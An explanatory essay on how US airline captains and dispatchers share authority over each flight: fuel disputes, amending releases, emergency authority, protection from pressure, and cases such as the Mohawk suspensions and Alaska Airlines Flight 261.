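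Captains don't have to give reasons for refusing to sign, so a dispatcher can't tell whether a captain who insists on more fuel thinks the flight is unsafe without it or would just be more comfortable with it. A captain can therefore use the veto to win an argument about comfort. Dispatchers have the same power over captains who want less fuel or a shorter route. In practice this may not matter much, because extra fuel usually costs the airline less than an argument at the gate. An airline that thinks a captain asks for too much can raise it later, though this also puts pressure on the captain.

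We can think of the captain and the dispatcher as each having a range of acceptable plans. Suppose the captain would accept any plan with at least 18,500 pounds of fuel, and the dispatcher any plan with at most 19,000. The flight can leave with any amount between 18,500 and 19,000 pounds. One of them would veto any amount outside that range, but they have to bargain to choose an amount within it. If the dispatcher's maximum were 18,000, no amount would satisfy them both, and they would have to change something other than the fuel.

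A dispatcher has a maximum fuel load because the weight of extra fuel makes a flight riskier in some ways, even as the fuel makes it safer in others. A heavier aircraft needs more runway to take off and to stop. It also climbs less well and may have to cruise lower, perhaps in the weather the crew wanted to avoid. Another ton on landing would hardly matter on Denver's very long runways, but on a short runway covered in snow it could add to the risk of sliding off the end while reducing the risk of running out of fuel during a long delay.

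The "most conservative course" rule works well when one person wants to go and the other doesn't, because staying on the ground is clearly more cautious. It also works for most fuel disputes, in which the dispatcher objects to the cost of carrying another 2,000 pounds. But if the captain fears running short and the dispatcher fears landing with the extra weight, each can claim to be the conservative one. The rule would then have to specify which danger counts for more, and no general rule could do that for every runway and forecast. Requiring both to believe the flight is safe handles this case better. If each considers the other's plan unsafe, the flight can't leave on either, and they have to find a third plan or stay on the ground.

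### What 2,000 pounds would cost

An aircraft burns some of its extra fuel just carrying the weight of that fuel. *Uncertainties that Flight Crews and Dispatchers Must Consider* (Trujillo, 1996), a NASA study of how airlines choose their fuel, gives a figure of about 4 percent of the unused fuel per hour. The figure came from correspondence with a retired United Airlines pilot, so it is a rule of thumb. The Denver flight takes about two hours, so it would burn about 8 percent of the extra 2,000 pounds, or 160 pounds. The captain would reach Denver with about 1,840 pounds of the extra fuel left, enough for 22 minutes.

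Makings's example of the A350 over the Atlantic implied a fuel price of about 59 cents a pound. At that price, burning an extra 160 pounds costs about $94, and the other 1,840 pounds stay in the tanks for the next flight. A few minutes of delay probably costs more than $94, so a sensible dispatcher will usually add the fuel.

This assumes the aircraft can carry the extra fuel. In the earlier example, the aircraft had room for only 750 pounds more than the planned fuel, so the captain's request would put it 1,250 pounds over its takeoff limit. The captain and the dispatcher then have a choice to make.

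Under the FAA handbook chapter, airlines should be able to limit the payload when hazardous weather or route conditions require more fuel. Here the airline would have to leave behind 1,250 pounds, or six or seven passengers with their bags. Leaving cargo behind instead, if there is any in the hold, would be much easier. The dispatcher should also check whether the estimate of the aircraft's weight without fuel is padded, since the final load may be lighter. The chapter requires dispatchers to be ready to amend the plan when the actual payload differs significantly from the estimate, and requires airlines to define "significantly."

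The table compares the main ways to settle the disagreement. The third column shows the fuel left for surprises at Denver after the expected 15 minutes of holding, without using the reserve or the fuel needed to reach the alternate. The figure for the nearer alternate is based on an airport that takes 1,200 pounds of fuel to reach, instead of the 2,000 for Colorado Springs.

| Settlement | Fuel at takeoff (pounds) | Left for surprises | What it costs |
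|---|---|---|---|
| The captain accepts the plan | 17,250 | 250 pounds (3 minutes) | Almost no margin |
| Add the 750 pounds that fit | 18,000 | 940 pounds (11 minutes) | About 60 pounds of extra burn |
| Name a nearer alternate | 17,250 | 1,050 pounds (13 minutes) | The nearer airport needs good enough weather, and may share Denver's |
| Add 750 pounds and name a nearer alternate | 18,000 | 1,740 pounds (21 minutes) | Both of the above |
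| Leave after the holding ends | 17,250 | 1,500 pounds (18 minutes) | A late departure |
| Add 2,000 pounds and remove 1,250 of payload | 19,250 | 2,190 pounds (26 minutes) | Six or seven passengers, or some cargo |
| No agreement | None | None | The flight doesn't leave |

Removing payload saves some fuel as well, so the aircraft in the sixth row burns only about 60 pounds more than planned.

The combination in the fourth row gives the captain most of the requested margin and leaves nobody behind. A captain and a dispatcher who argue only about the 2,000 pounds might miss it. Whether it is as safe as the option in the sixth row depends on the weather, because an alternate 20 miles from Denver is little use if the same line of storms closes both airports. Under the FAA chapter, inspectors should also check that airlines and captains take particular care over alternates in mountainous areas.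 A captain could reasonably reject the combination on these grounds and insist on removing the payload.

Waiting is attractive if the holding will end, because it uses no fuel and solves the problem that prompted the captain's request. But crews can work only so many hours, and the storm may arrive in the meantime. If the forecast improved enough that Denver no longer required an alternate, the 2,000 pounds of fuel set aside for Colorado Springs could be used for holding, giving the captain the full amount requested. The aircraft would carry the same fuel as before but would have no planned place to go if Denver closed.

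### How often captains ask for more

Disputes like this seem to be rare for each captain and fairly common for each dispatcher. Trujillo surveyed 18 pilots at four airlines and nine dispatchers at three. The pilots reported asking for extra fuel about once every 79 flights, after Trujillo dropped one extreme answer. Trujillo assumes that a pilot flies eight flights a week and that a domestic dispatcher handles about 35 a day. At those rates, a captain would ask about once every ten weeks, while a dispatcher would get a request roughly every other day.

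The same pilots thought that dispatchers included enough fuel about 67 percent of the time. That figure probably comes from a scale running from "never" to "always" rather than a count of flights. If it were a count, then on a typical run of 79 flights the pilots would have been unhappy with the fuel on 26 and asked for more on one. Silence on the other 25 would be worrying, since captains aren't supposed to sign for a flight they don't believe is safe, though a pilot may think a plan is slightly short of fuel without thinking it is unsafe. A sample of 18 is too small to show why the 67 percent and the one request in 79 flights don't fit together well.

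Munro and Mogford found that dispatchers anticipate requests, which could also explain why requests are rare. The number of requests therefore measures open disagreement but is a poor measure of how much fuel captains want. Trujillo writes that the captain's discretionary addition, which reflects experience of the route and personal comfort, is probably the least understood step in choosing the fuel.

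The habit is also much more expensive than the disputes. Suppose an airline operates 2,000 flights a day like the Denver flight. If captains asked for 2,000 extra pounds of fuel on one flight in 79, carrying it would cost about $2,400 a day, or less than $900,000 a year. If dispatchers added the same amount to every flight to avoid the phone calls, it would cost about $69 million a year. An airline trying to save money therefore has much better reason to examine routine additions than to argue with a captain who has a specific concern about that night's flight.

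Trujillo also tried to find out what contingency fuel is used for. Two recently retired pilots listed 59 things that can go wrong and estimated how often each happens and how much fuel it takes. The working pilots and dispatchers then corrected the list and its estimates. Weather accounted for 58 percent of the reserve fuel used and air traffic control for 28 percent. The total for a Boeing 757 came to about 274,000 pounds a year. If that is the total for one crew flying eight flights a week, it averages about 660 pounds a flight. These figures are estimates, not aircraft records, and the respondents started from the retired pilots' numbers, which tends to pull answers toward those numbers.

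Even an accurate average wouldn't settle the Denver dispute. Most flights use little of their contingency fuel and a few use all of it, and the captain and the dispatcher disagree about which kind this one will be. Trujillo found that crews regularly land with most of the fuel they planned to have left. Carrying fuel that goes unused isn't necessarily wasteful, because it protects the flight if it burns more than expected.

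Crews on flights over water planned to land with 2.3 times as much fuel as crews on domestic flights, although by Trujillo's calculation the regulations required only about 1.1 times as much in reserve. Trujillo concluded that the overwater crews were landing with twice the legal requirement, which is true only if the domestic crews were close to their own minimum. The overwater crews may have misunderstood the rules for long flights, distrusted long-range forecasts, or disliked being far from land with what they felt was too little fuel. A dispatcher could clear up a misunderstanding in one call but would find it harder to argue with discomfort, and a captain who finds the amount unsafe is entitled to refuse.

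### What pilots report

Pilots and dispatchers can confidentially report safety problems to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA's *Fuel Management Issues* (2008) contains 50 of these reports, some from private pilots, and several describe disagreements with an airline over fuel.

Three pilots complained about airline fuel policy. The captain of a small regional jet reported that the airline had halved its standard fuel allowance for holding and was now pressing dispatchers and crews not to add fuel for operational reasons. A Boeing 737 captain said the airline's flight plans didn't reflect how much fuel flights really needed, and a Boeing 757 pilot reported that the airline was dispatching aircraft with unrealistically low minimum fuel loads. The regional captain described the dispatchers as under the same pressure as the crews, so a dispatcher who turns down a request for fuel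 may privately agree with the captain.

Another report shows why captains worry that a legal fuel load can leave them with very few choices after one ordinary delay. Controllers told a regional jet to hold when it had minimum fuel, no alternate and nothing extra for delays, and the crew declared an emergency to reach their destination sooner.

On some flights, a disagreement before departure would have helped. An Airbus A319 crew discovered shortly after takeoff that the forecast for their destination required an alternate. The release didn't include enough fuel for one, so they had to divert. Another crew, on the way to an airport with bad weather, found that they had no approach charts for any of the three alternates the dispatcher had assigned.

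These reports are voluntary, and NASA warns that the number of reports on a subject can't be used to infer how common it is. The number is at most a lower limit on how many events occurred. Nobody investigates the reports further, and nobody can check them afterwards because NASA removes the names. The collection also dates from November 2008, a few months after oil reached a record price, so airlines may have been cutting fuel more aggressively than usual. The system's successes are largely missing, because people have little reason to report a disagreement that ended with another 2,000 pounds of fuel in the tanks and an uneventful flight.

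### Replacing the person who refused

A manager might be able to get around the veto by replacing the captain or dispatcher who refused. Section 121.663 requires the signatures of the captain and "an authorized aircraft dispatcher", which could be any authorized dispatcher at the airline. The FAA handbook chapter makes each airline responsible for designating the captain of each flight. Airlines already replace captains and dispatchers all the time for ordinary reasons, such as a shift ending or a captain falling ill.

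Little in writing seems to prevent an airline from replacing a signer who refuses a flight. Neither Section 121.663 nor the FAA's 2016 guidance bans this. Under the 1937 rules, a pilot couldn't ask another dispatcher after one refused a flight, but the current section has no equivalent.

Some other provisions make it harder for an airline to get around an objection by replacing the person who raised it. The replacement must personally believe that the flight is safe, and a new dispatcher must be thoroughly familiar with the weather before releasing it. A manager without operational control who takes a dispatcher off a flight to get a different answer is arguably impeding the dispatcher's duties, which the FAA's guidance forbids. But a chief dispatcher or a director of operations may have operational control, so that prohibition might not apply to them. The dispatcher must also cancel or replan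 a flight that the captain considers unsafe as planned. On a strict reading, a captain's refusal triggers that duty at once, and the airline can't give the same plan to another captain. On a looser reading, once the airline has designated a new captain, only the new captain's opinion counts.

Replacing captains until one agrees to fly would largely defeat the veto. Suppose 60 percent of an airline's captains would refuse a particular flight. If the airline has to accept the assigned captain's answer, the flight has a 60 percent chance of staying on the ground. If it can ask three captains in turn, the flight stays on the ground only if all three refuse, and the chance of that is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 percent. This assumes the captains decide independently. A captain who knows that two colleagues have refused would probably be more careful, so it matters a great deal whether anyone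 tells the third captain about the earlier refusals, which Section 121.663 doesn't require.

Whether it is fair to replace someone who refuses to sign depends on the reason for the refusal. If a captain refuses because of exhaustion, a rested captain removes the danger. The same is true of replacing a dispatcher who is too busy to plan the flight properly. But if the captain refuses because there is too little fuel for the delays at Denver, the danger remains, because a new captain will face the same delays with the same fuel. A fair procedure would let the airline replace a signer whose reasons were personal, but would require a changed plan, or at least new information, if the objection was to the flight itself.

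The gap is probably wider for dispatchers than for captains, because another dispatcher may be sitting at the next desk. Finding another captain can take hours, and by then a change in the weather may have resolved the disagreement.

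## Changing the plan after both have signed

Suppose the captain and the dispatcher of the Denver flight settle their argument by adding the 750 pounds of fuel that fit, and both sign for 18,000 pounds. Twenty minutes later, the aircraft is queuing for the runway in Chicago when air traffic control sends a new route to a cockpit screen. The route goes around a line of storms over Iowa and adds 12 minutes. The captain could accept it by pressing a button, and other aircraft are waiting behind.

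### A new route on the taxiway

Joseph Cook asked whether a pilot could accept a new route by data link without the dispatcher's agreement. In a letter to Cook, FAA attorney Sanchez (2015) wrote that a pilot cannot do this before takeoff. The pilot and dispatcher are jointly responsible for the plan, including the new route, so the dispatcher has to consider the route and agree to it.

The dispatcher's answer matters here because the detour would burn another 1,000 pounds of fuel. With 18,000 pounds at takeoff, the flight had only about 940 pounds to spare after the expected holding at Denver, so the new route would leave it about 60 pounds short. A captain might guess that fuel would be tight, but the dispatcher can calculate the shortfall and may also know whether Denver is still holding arrivals.

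The letter allows one exception. If the captain and the dispatcher agreed during planning that the flight could safely use any of several routes, the captain may accept one of those without calling. Sanchez relies on a 1990 FAA letter to Glenn Morse about the routes controllers use to steer traffic around severe weather. The two signers must have worked out the fuel for those routes and considered aircraft performance, weather and delays. It is not enough for the dispatcher to tell the captain to take whatever the controllers offer.

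Agreeing on routes in advance helps the crew avoid discussions while taxiing, when section 121.542 of the eCFR allows them to do only what the safe operation of the aircraft requires. A call about fuel is allowed, but it still takes a pilot's attention away from the taxiway.

A release may need to change for reasons other than a new route, such as equipment failing during taxi or a final load that is heavier than planned. Whenever the flight can't operate as originally released, the airline must amend the release, following its own procedures. Under the FAA's 2016 guidance, the dispatcher and captain must both agree again to any change that requires an amendment.

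Under the FAA's draft handbook for inspectors, an amendment should record the reason for the change, its conditions and limits, who authorized it, who agreed, and when it takes effect. An amendment that adds an airport should also include that airport's weather and official notices. An original release doesn't have to give reasons, so an amendment can be more informative than the release it changes. Crews can write an amendment on the paper release, send it electronically or agree to it by radio. Airlines normally have to keep radio recordings for only 30 days, but they must keep an amendment for three months, like the release.

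### Either can object, but the captain decides

After takeoff, the dispatcher remains responsible for monitoring the flight and for canceling or redispatching it. Section 121.601 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires the dispatcher to tell the captain about any new weather or problems with facilities that may affect safety. On a charter flight, the captain must obtain this information.

Under Section 121.627, the captain may not let a flight continue toward an airport if either the captain or the dispatcher thinks the flight can't be completed safely, unless the captain believes "there is no safer procedure". In that case, continuing is an emergency.

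So the dispatcher's doubt is enough to rule out continuing as planned, but only the captain can decide that the alternatives are no safer. In Part 125 of the eCFR, which covers large aircraft that don't fly for the paying public, the equivalent rule mentions only the captain's opinion. Under section 121.627, only the captain's opinion counts for charter flights too, even though the director of operations shares responsibility for them.

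The exception could cover many of the cases the rule is meant to govern, because a captain who thinks the dispatcher is wrong about the danger will often also think that continuing is the safest choice. But the captain has to compare continuing with the alternatives, and expecting the flight to be fine is not enough if another airport would be safer.

In an emergency that needs an immediate decision, section 121.557 lets the captain take any action the captain considers necessary and depart from the rules as far as safety requires. A dispatcher who learns of an emergency during the flight must tell the captain, find out the captain's decision and have it recorded. A dispatcher who can't reach the captain must declare an emergency and take whatever action seems necessary.

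Whoever uses this authority must keep air traffic control and the dispatch center informed. The person who declared the emergency must also send the FAA a written report of any deviation from the rules. Dispatchers have 10 days from the emergency to send it, and captains have 10 days from their return to their home base. This requirement probably discourages casual use of the authority a little, though a captain who is worried about the aircraft should not be thinking about the report.

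In an April 28, 2010 reply to Mark Monse, the FAA (2010) confirmed that a dispatcher may declare an in-flight emergency alone only if the dispatcher can't reach the captain or loses contact. The dispatcher can't declare one against the captain's decision. The captain has the final authority to decide that an action is necessary even if it breaks a rule. The FAA's 2016 guidance is slightly looser. It gives "impossible or impractical" communication as an example of when a dispatcher may act alone, though it would be unwise for a dispatcher to treat a merely inconvenient call as impractical.

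### Why one person has the last word

A disagreement at the gate leaves the aircraft parked, but in the air the Denver flight burns 5,000 pounds of fuel an hour, so a ten-minute argument uses more than 800 pounds. Somebody has to be able to choose between continuing and diverting, because if the captain and the dispatcher each had an absolute veto, one could block continuing while the other blocked diverting, and the aircraft would burn the fuel it needed for either.

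The captain is the obvious person to make the final decision, because he or she can see the weather ahead, knows the state of the aircraft and can act if the radio fails. A dispatcher who overruled the captain would still need the captain to carry out the decision. In the dispatcher's favor, TWA argued in the 1930s that someone away from the strain of flying can think more clearly. That is a good reason to require the captain to listen to the dispatcher, but a weaker reason to let the dispatcher command an aircraft from several states away.

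A decision can sometimes be shared even after takeoff. On some long charter flights, the airline releases the aircraft to a nearer airport and plans to extend the trip in flight if there is enough fuel. Under the FAA's guidance, the flight can continue to the more distant airport only if the captain and the director of operations, or the director's delegate, communicate and agree within two hours of the point where the extension begins. Requiring agreement works here because the flight still has a safe place to land if they disagree.

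Section 121.631 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires someone to review the alternate airports for the remote part of a route before the aircraft enters it, and to tell the crew about any changes since departure. If the weather at one of them has become too bad for landing, the flight can't continue unless an amendment adds a suitable replacement. The crew can usually still turn back at that point.

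Shared vetoes make sense as long as stopping is safe. Whether stopping is safe should also be settled before withdrawing an AI model that people already rely on.

### About four minutes

A dispatcher can do little to help the captain without a way to reach the aircraft. The eCFR's *Communications facilities* rule, section 121.99, requires airlines to have "reliable and rapid" communication between the aircraft and the dispatch office over the entire route under normal conditions. Except in an emergency, the link must be independent of any system operated by the US government, including air traffic control's. That independence matters when the captain and dispatcher need to discuss a route that controllers have just refused.

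People in the industry often describe this as a four-minute rule, but section 121.99 doesn't specify a number. Bechdolt (2010), in *Legal Interpretation of 14 C.F.R. § 121.99*, traced the figure to a May 1977 memo in which the FAA interpreted "rapid" to mean that the caller could make contact in less than four minutes. The FAA proposed adding the four-minute limit to the regulation in 2002. Most commenters objected because radio contact over oceans and the poles was unreliable and satellite equipment was expensive. The FAA dropped the proposal in 2007 and, according to Bechdolt, generally accepts four to five minutes. Its 2016 guidance still gives "4 minutes or less".

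An airliner covers about 30 nautical miles in four minutes, and the Denver flight would burn about 330 pounds of fuel in that time. A four-minute delay is short enough for discussing a storm an hour ahead but much too long for an engine fire, which is another reason the captain needs authority to act alone.

The contact doesn't have to be by voice on most flights. *AGC Response to Request for Legal Interpretation regarding Long-Range Communication system (LRCS)*, a 2023 memo by Megan-Posch, confirmed that airlines may use text messages but must provide voice links on flights far from suitable airports wherever voice is available. *When Verbal Is Better* (Laster, 2026) calls the text system a great link between crews and dispatchers but warns that it has limits. A text is fine for a new forecast but probably worse than a call for a disagreement, since neither person can hear that the other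 is worried.

The link can also carry pressure to keep flying, which became an issue after the crash of Alaska Airlines Flight 261 in 2000.

### Diverting the Denver flight

Now suppose the controllers withdraw the detour and the flight leaves on its original route. Ninety minutes later it is half an hour from Denver with about 10,500 pounds of fuel, and a new forecast puts the weather at Colorado Springs, its alternate, below the required limits.

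The dispatcher must tell the captain. Under Section 121.631, the flight can't continue to Denver unless the release lists an alternate with a good enough forecast, but the captain and the dispatcher can amend the release to add one within the aircraft's fuel range. The dispatcher suggests Cheyenne, Wyoming, which has clear weather and would take 2,200 pounds of fuel to reach from Denver. The captain agrees, and they record the amendment.

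Controllers then put the flight in a holding pattern ten minutes from Denver. The table shows the fuel at each stage. (The figures are again invented, and they ignore the small amount burned to carry the extra 750 pounds.)

| Stage | Fuel on board (pounds) | Needed for Denver, the alternate and 45 minutes | Spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half an hour from Denver, with Colorado Springs as the alternate | 10,500 | 8,250 | 2,250 (27 minutes) |
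| The same moment, with Cheyenne instead | 10,500 | 8,450 | 2,050 (25 minutes) |
| After 15 minutes of holding | 7,580 | 6,780 | 800 (10 minutes) |

The controllers now say the flight will have to hold for another 30 minutes. The dispatcher sees a second storm moving toward the airport and no longer thinks the flight can reach Denver safely, but the captain can see a gap between the storms and thinks it can.

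Before departure, the dispatcher's opinion would have been enough to keep the aircraft at the gate. In flight, the captain can't continue toward Denver against that opinion unless the captain believes no other option is safer. Cheyenne is clear and the aircraft has plenty of fuel to get there, so the captain would find that hard to believe and should divert.

The dispatcher then redispatches the flight to Cheyenne. The airport must be authorized for that type of aircraft, and the new plan has to meet the weather and fuel rules at the time of the change. Flying there directly from the holding pattern takes about 1,900 pounds of fuel. The 45-minute reserve brings the total to 5,650 pounds, which leaves 1,930 pounds to spare. Since the weather is good, Cheyenne doesn't need an alternate of its own.

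If a disabled aircraft had just closed Cheyenne's only usable runway, the captain might instead decide that the gap in the storms was the least dangerous option left. The dispatcher could disagree and suggest other airports, but couldn't forbid the approach or override the captain by declaring an emergency. The captain would continue to Denver under emergency authority, and the dispatcher would have the decision recorded and keep sending information.

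If the dispatcher had tried to warn the crew about the runway and couldn't get through, the dispatcher would have to declare the emergency. That might mean asking controllers to pass on a message or keep a path to Denver clear.

### Control in one place and information in another

All of this assumes that the captain and the dispatcher know when they need to talk. The NASA-funded study *Alternative Architectures for Distributed Cooperative Problem-Solving in the National Airspace System* (Smith, Billings and colleagues, 1999) describes a flight on which they didn't know.

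A Boeing 727 was flying from Dallas to Miami when its dispatcher noticed a line of thunderstorms stretching from Tampa Bay toward Miami. The dispatcher called the captain and suggested flying across to the east coast of Florida and approaching Miami from the northeast, ahead of the weather. The captain agreed, the controllers approved, and the aircraft turned east.

The next group of controllers refused the new route because the east coast was too busy. They sent the aircraft back to its original route down the west coast and slowed it to 180 knots, which increased its fuel burn. Nobody told the dispatcher, who was responsible for about 30 other flights and thought this one was taken care of.

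The storms then closed Miami, and the aircraft had to hold. The captain didn't call the dispatcher until this point. Every usable alternate either had storms or was on the far side of them, and the airline wasn't authorized to land the aircraft at Key West. Low on fuel, the crew eventually flew through the line of storms in very heavy turbulence and landed at Miami. Nobody was seriously injured.

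The weather had developed as the dispatcher predicted. But the captain and the controllers were deciding the route, while the dispatcher and the FAA's traffic managers had the information about where the storms were going. According to Smith and colleagues, the rules require the crew to notify the dispatcher of a "significant" deviation from the plan. The captain may not have thought this deviation was significant, since it returned the aircraft to the route that the captain and dispatcher had originally signed for. The captain needed the dispatcher's weather information to see why the change mattered.

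One remedy in the study is to show crews the same large-scale weather picture. It would probably have worked in this case, because the captain would have seen the trap before accepting the turn back. But Smith and colleagues warn against applying it everywhere. A captain with all the information for every possible problem would have too much to take in. Crews with their own weather picture might also call the dispatcher less often, which would weaken the check a second person provides.

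The other remedy is to make sure the conversation happens. Better training could make pilots more likely to call, or software could alert the dispatcher when a flight's route changes significantly. The software's designers would have to decide which changes are significant, and dispatchers might stop watching flights that hadn't set off an alert. It's also harder to detect a change that should have happened but didn't. An alert could easily have caught the 727's abrupt turn back to the southwest, but it might miss a crew that kept flying toward a closing airport.

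Smith and colleagues favor combining several remedies so that one can catch problems another misses. This is sensible, but a single incident can't show how often crews and dispatchers lose touch like this or how well any of the remedies would work. Pilots and dispatchers still divide the work in much the same way. PSA Airlines, a regional carrier, says its pilots focus on flying while its dispatchers keep a broader view across multiple flights.

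A dispatcher with 30 flights also needs time to act on an alert. The FAA warns in its guidance that one emergency can distract a dispatcher enough to endanger other flights, and it asks airlines to have procedures for moving those flights to a colleague. These procedures help once somebody has recognized the emergency, but nobody recognized it for most of the 727's flight down the west coast.

An easier precaution would have been for the captain and the dispatcher to agree, when they chose the eastern route, on what to do if controllers refused it. Even "call me if they turn you back" would have been enough to bring the dispatcher back into the decision while the aircraft could still land elsewhere.

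## Protecting the signers from pressure

The captain of the Denver flight can keep the aircraft at the gate by refusing to sign. But section 121.663 doesn't cover what the airline may do afterward to a captain or dispatcher who refuses. If they know they could lose their jobs, or even two weeks' pay, for refusing, some will sign for flights they have doubts about, and nobody will be able to tell from the signatures.

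### Two suspensions at Mohawk Airlines

Mohawk Airlines, a regional carrier in the Northeast, suspended two pilots for 15 days each after they refused, on separate occasions, to fly a scheduled flight in bad weather. Both aircraft were BAC 1-11 jets with broken autopilots, and the pilots thought that flying them in that weather would be unsafe. The FAA did not claim that the pilots had acted in bad faith.

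Their union, the Air Line Pilots Association, complained to the FAA. The union relied on a rule that makes the captain the "final authority" on the operation of the aircraft, on section 121.663, and on a ban on threatening or interfering with crew members performing their duties aboard. It wanted the FAA to order Mohawk to stop and to post a notice promising not to do it again. The FAA dismissed the complaint, and the union went to court. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against the pilots in *Air Line Pilots Ass'n, Int'l v. Fed. Aviation Admin* (1971).

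Some of the FAA's reasons were very weak. Its investigator had concluded that the captain's final authority didn't apply because a parked aircraft is not "in operation", and that Mohawk couldn't have interfered with the pilots because they never flew. By that logic, an airline could punish every successful refusal, since each one leaves the aircraft parked. The judges wrote that part of this reasoning "taxes our credulity" and that they would have reversed the FAA if it had offered nothing else. They held that interference doesn't have to succeed to count, and that punishing the pilots for refusing would clearly be intimidation if they had a right to refuse that the FAA protected.

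The FAA won on the minimum equipment list. The BAC 1-11's list allowed it to fly with its autopilot out of service. The FAA argued that its authority to write such lists limits the captain's authority, so a captain has no FAA-protected right to refuse a flight over equipment that the list doesn't require. Otherwise, any captain could overrule the agency's judgment about what an aircraft needs.

The judges found this difficult because the pilots had objected to the combination of a broken autopilot and bad weather, and captains are supposed to judge the weather. But the judges reasoned that the power to write the list must include the power to decide that some equipment is unnecessary in any weather. The FAA's position was therefore "not irrational", which was enough because courts at the time readily deferred to an agency's interpretation of its own regulations.

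In a footnote, the court described another way to read the rules, with the equipment list as a minimum. Captains could not fly without the required equipment, but they could still refuse in good faith a flight that seemed unsafe even with all of it working. This seems the better reading, because the people who write an equipment list can't foresee every combination of defect, storm and runway, and section 121.663 already requires the signers to believe the flight is safe as well as legal.

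Airlines had relied on that reading two years earlier. In 1969 the FAA proposed requiring a working autopilot on the BAC 1-11. The airlines objected, arguing in part that captains could already refuse an aircraft with inoperative equipment "when conditions dictate regardless of MEL [minimum equipment list] requirements." The FAA dropped the proposal. One airline later suspended two pilots for exercising the discretion that the industry had cited against a stricter rule.

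The decision didn't oblige anyone to fly. Both pilots had used their vetoes, and the vetoes had worked. They lost only their claim that the FAA had to protect them from the consequences. According to another footnote, the pilots won a grievance under their union contract over the same two incidents. The judges heard about the award at oral argument, so the grievance ended before the court case did.

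### Whether the ruling still governs

The decision is probably still a precedent in the D.C. Circuit, but a narrow one. It covers refusals over equipment that the minimum equipment list allows to be out of service. It does not cover a captain who refuses because of fuel or because of weather alone, and that captain could use the court's remarks about intimidation to argue against the airline.

The FAA's position in 1971 was broader. In its dismissal letter, it told the union that if a pilot's demands were "in excess of the minimums required by regulation", management could question the pilot's adherence to company policy. That would cover the captain of the Denver flight, who wants 2,000 pounds more than the plan provides, when the plan already meets the legal minimum. The D.C. Circuit quoted the letter but accepted only the argument about equipment.

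The ruling's legal basis is also weaker now. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Supreme Court kept but narrowed the practice of deferring to agencies' interpretations of their own regulations. A court must first try to work out the regulation's meaning for itself, and the interpretation has to be the agency's official position. In the Mohawk case, the interpretation came in a letter from a branch chief in the FAA's Boston area office. A court hearing the same facts today might give that letter little weight and could well prefer the reading in the footnote. The FAA could also adopt that reading without going to court, because the judges held only that its interpretation was permissible.

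None of this helps dispatchers much. The ban on interference that the union cited protects crew members aboard an aircraft, and dispatchers work on the ground. If an airline suspended a dispatcher for refusing a flight, the dispatcher would have to rely on section 121.663 alone or look outside the FAA's rules.

### What the crew of Flight 261 heard

Pressure on a captain can also come from the dispatcher. The best-known example is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed off California on January 31, 2000, killing all 88 people aboard. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, published a transcript of the cockpit recording in *Loss of Control and Impact with Pacific Ocean, Alaska Airlines Flight 261* (2003).

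The MD-83 was flying from Puerto Vallarta, Mexico, to Seattle, with a stop in San Francisco. About 13 minutes after takeoff, its horizontal stabilizer jammed. This movable tail surface keeps the aircraft balanced in pitch. The pilots flew mostly by hand for almost two hours. By 3:50 p.m. they and the airline's dispatch and maintenance staff in Seattle were discussing whether to land in Los Angeles instead.

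Maintenance asked whether there was "a specific reason you prefer LA over San Francisco". The captain wanted a dry runway with the wind blowing along it. The dispatcher then reported light wind and good visibility in San Francisco. The dispatcher said the airline would of course accept Los Angeles "for safety reasons", but air traffic restrictions would probably keep the plane there for an hour to an hour and a half before it could leave again.

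The captain didn't want to hear about traffic restrictions and replied, "I'm concerned about overflying suitable airports." Two minutes later, the captain told a flight attendant that the mention of traffic restrictions was surprising, since the aircraft wouldn't be going anywhere for a while after it landed. The flight attendant suggested that people on the ground were applying pressure. The captain answered, "Well, no, yea."

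The captain had also asked for help from one of the airline's instructors, but nobody answered. The dispatcher added that the runway in San Francisco was probably dry. But when the captain compared the winds and explained that landing in Los Angeles would be slower and therefore safer, the dispatcher replied, about five minutes after the remark about delays, "that'll mean LAX then for you."

At 4:09 p.m., while talking to a mechanic in Los Angeles, the captain apparently tried the stabilizer's main motor again. The jam gave way and the aircraft dived. The pilots recovered, but ten minutes later the mechanism failed completely.

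The NTSB concluded that the decision to divert to Los Angeles was "prudent and appropriate", and that dispatch personnel "appear to have attempted to influence" the crew to continue to San Francisco. It attributed the accident to the failure of worn screw threads in the stabilizer mechanism, which the airline had not lubricated enough. The contributing factors were the airline's longer intervals between lubrications and inspections, the FAA's approval of those intervals, and a design with no backup if the threads failed. The NTSB did not list the apparent attempt to influence the crew as a cause or contributing factor.

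Investigators also did not find that the conversation delayed the landing, or that a quicker decision would have saved anyone. After choosing Los Angeles, the captain planned to stay at altitude for a while to burn fuel and prepare. Investigators considered it understandable that the crew hadn't returned to Puerto Vallarta at the start, since no checklist required them to land as soon as possible and they couldn't have known how badly the mechanism was damaged.

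The finding about dispatch needs the word "appear" because the start of the conversation is missing and investigators' accounts differ on the remark about delays. The surviving recording begins at 3:49 p.m., although the crew had probably been talking to the airline since about 3:21. Ivey and Brenner (2000), in *Operations/Human Performance Group Chairman's Factual Report*, described the remark as a warning about holding at San Francisco, which would have been a reason to divert. The final report describes it as a warning about departures from Los Angeles, and the transcript supports that.

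A dispatcher may mention a delay simply because dispatchers normally keep track of delays, and on an ordinary diversion a captain might want to know. But this captain was deciding where to land an aircraft with a jammed tail, and the next departure time was irrelevant to that decision. Captains have the final say in flight, and this captain used that authority, so the remark didn't change the decision, though a less confident captain might have given in.

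The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2003), a letter to the head of the FAA, asked for inspectors to check that airlines train dispatchers and maintenance staff to support pilots during a dangerous malfunction. It also asked for the inspectors to tell these employees not to suggest continuing a flight to stay on schedule.

### Separating the business from the decision

The FAA published its guidance on operational control, Advisory Circular 120-101, in June 2010, more than seven years after that recommendation. (The version in use since 2016 has minor updates.) In the background section, the FAA repeats the recommendation about scheduling and explains that the circular follows from the January 2000 accident, without naming Alaska Airlines.

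The circular addresses the common airline practice of putting dispatch in the same operations center as departments that answer to marketing, customer service or finance. This is convenient because canceling one flight affects aircraft, crews and passengers across the network. It also puts the dispatcher in the same room as people whose job is to keep flights on time.

The FAA wants airlines' manuals to describe "a clear separation between business management and operational control". Marketing and finance should have no authority over operational control at the expense of safety. Anyone in a position to exercise control over operations must have the training and experience for it. Supporting departments should not interfere when a captain or dispatcher uses emergency authority.

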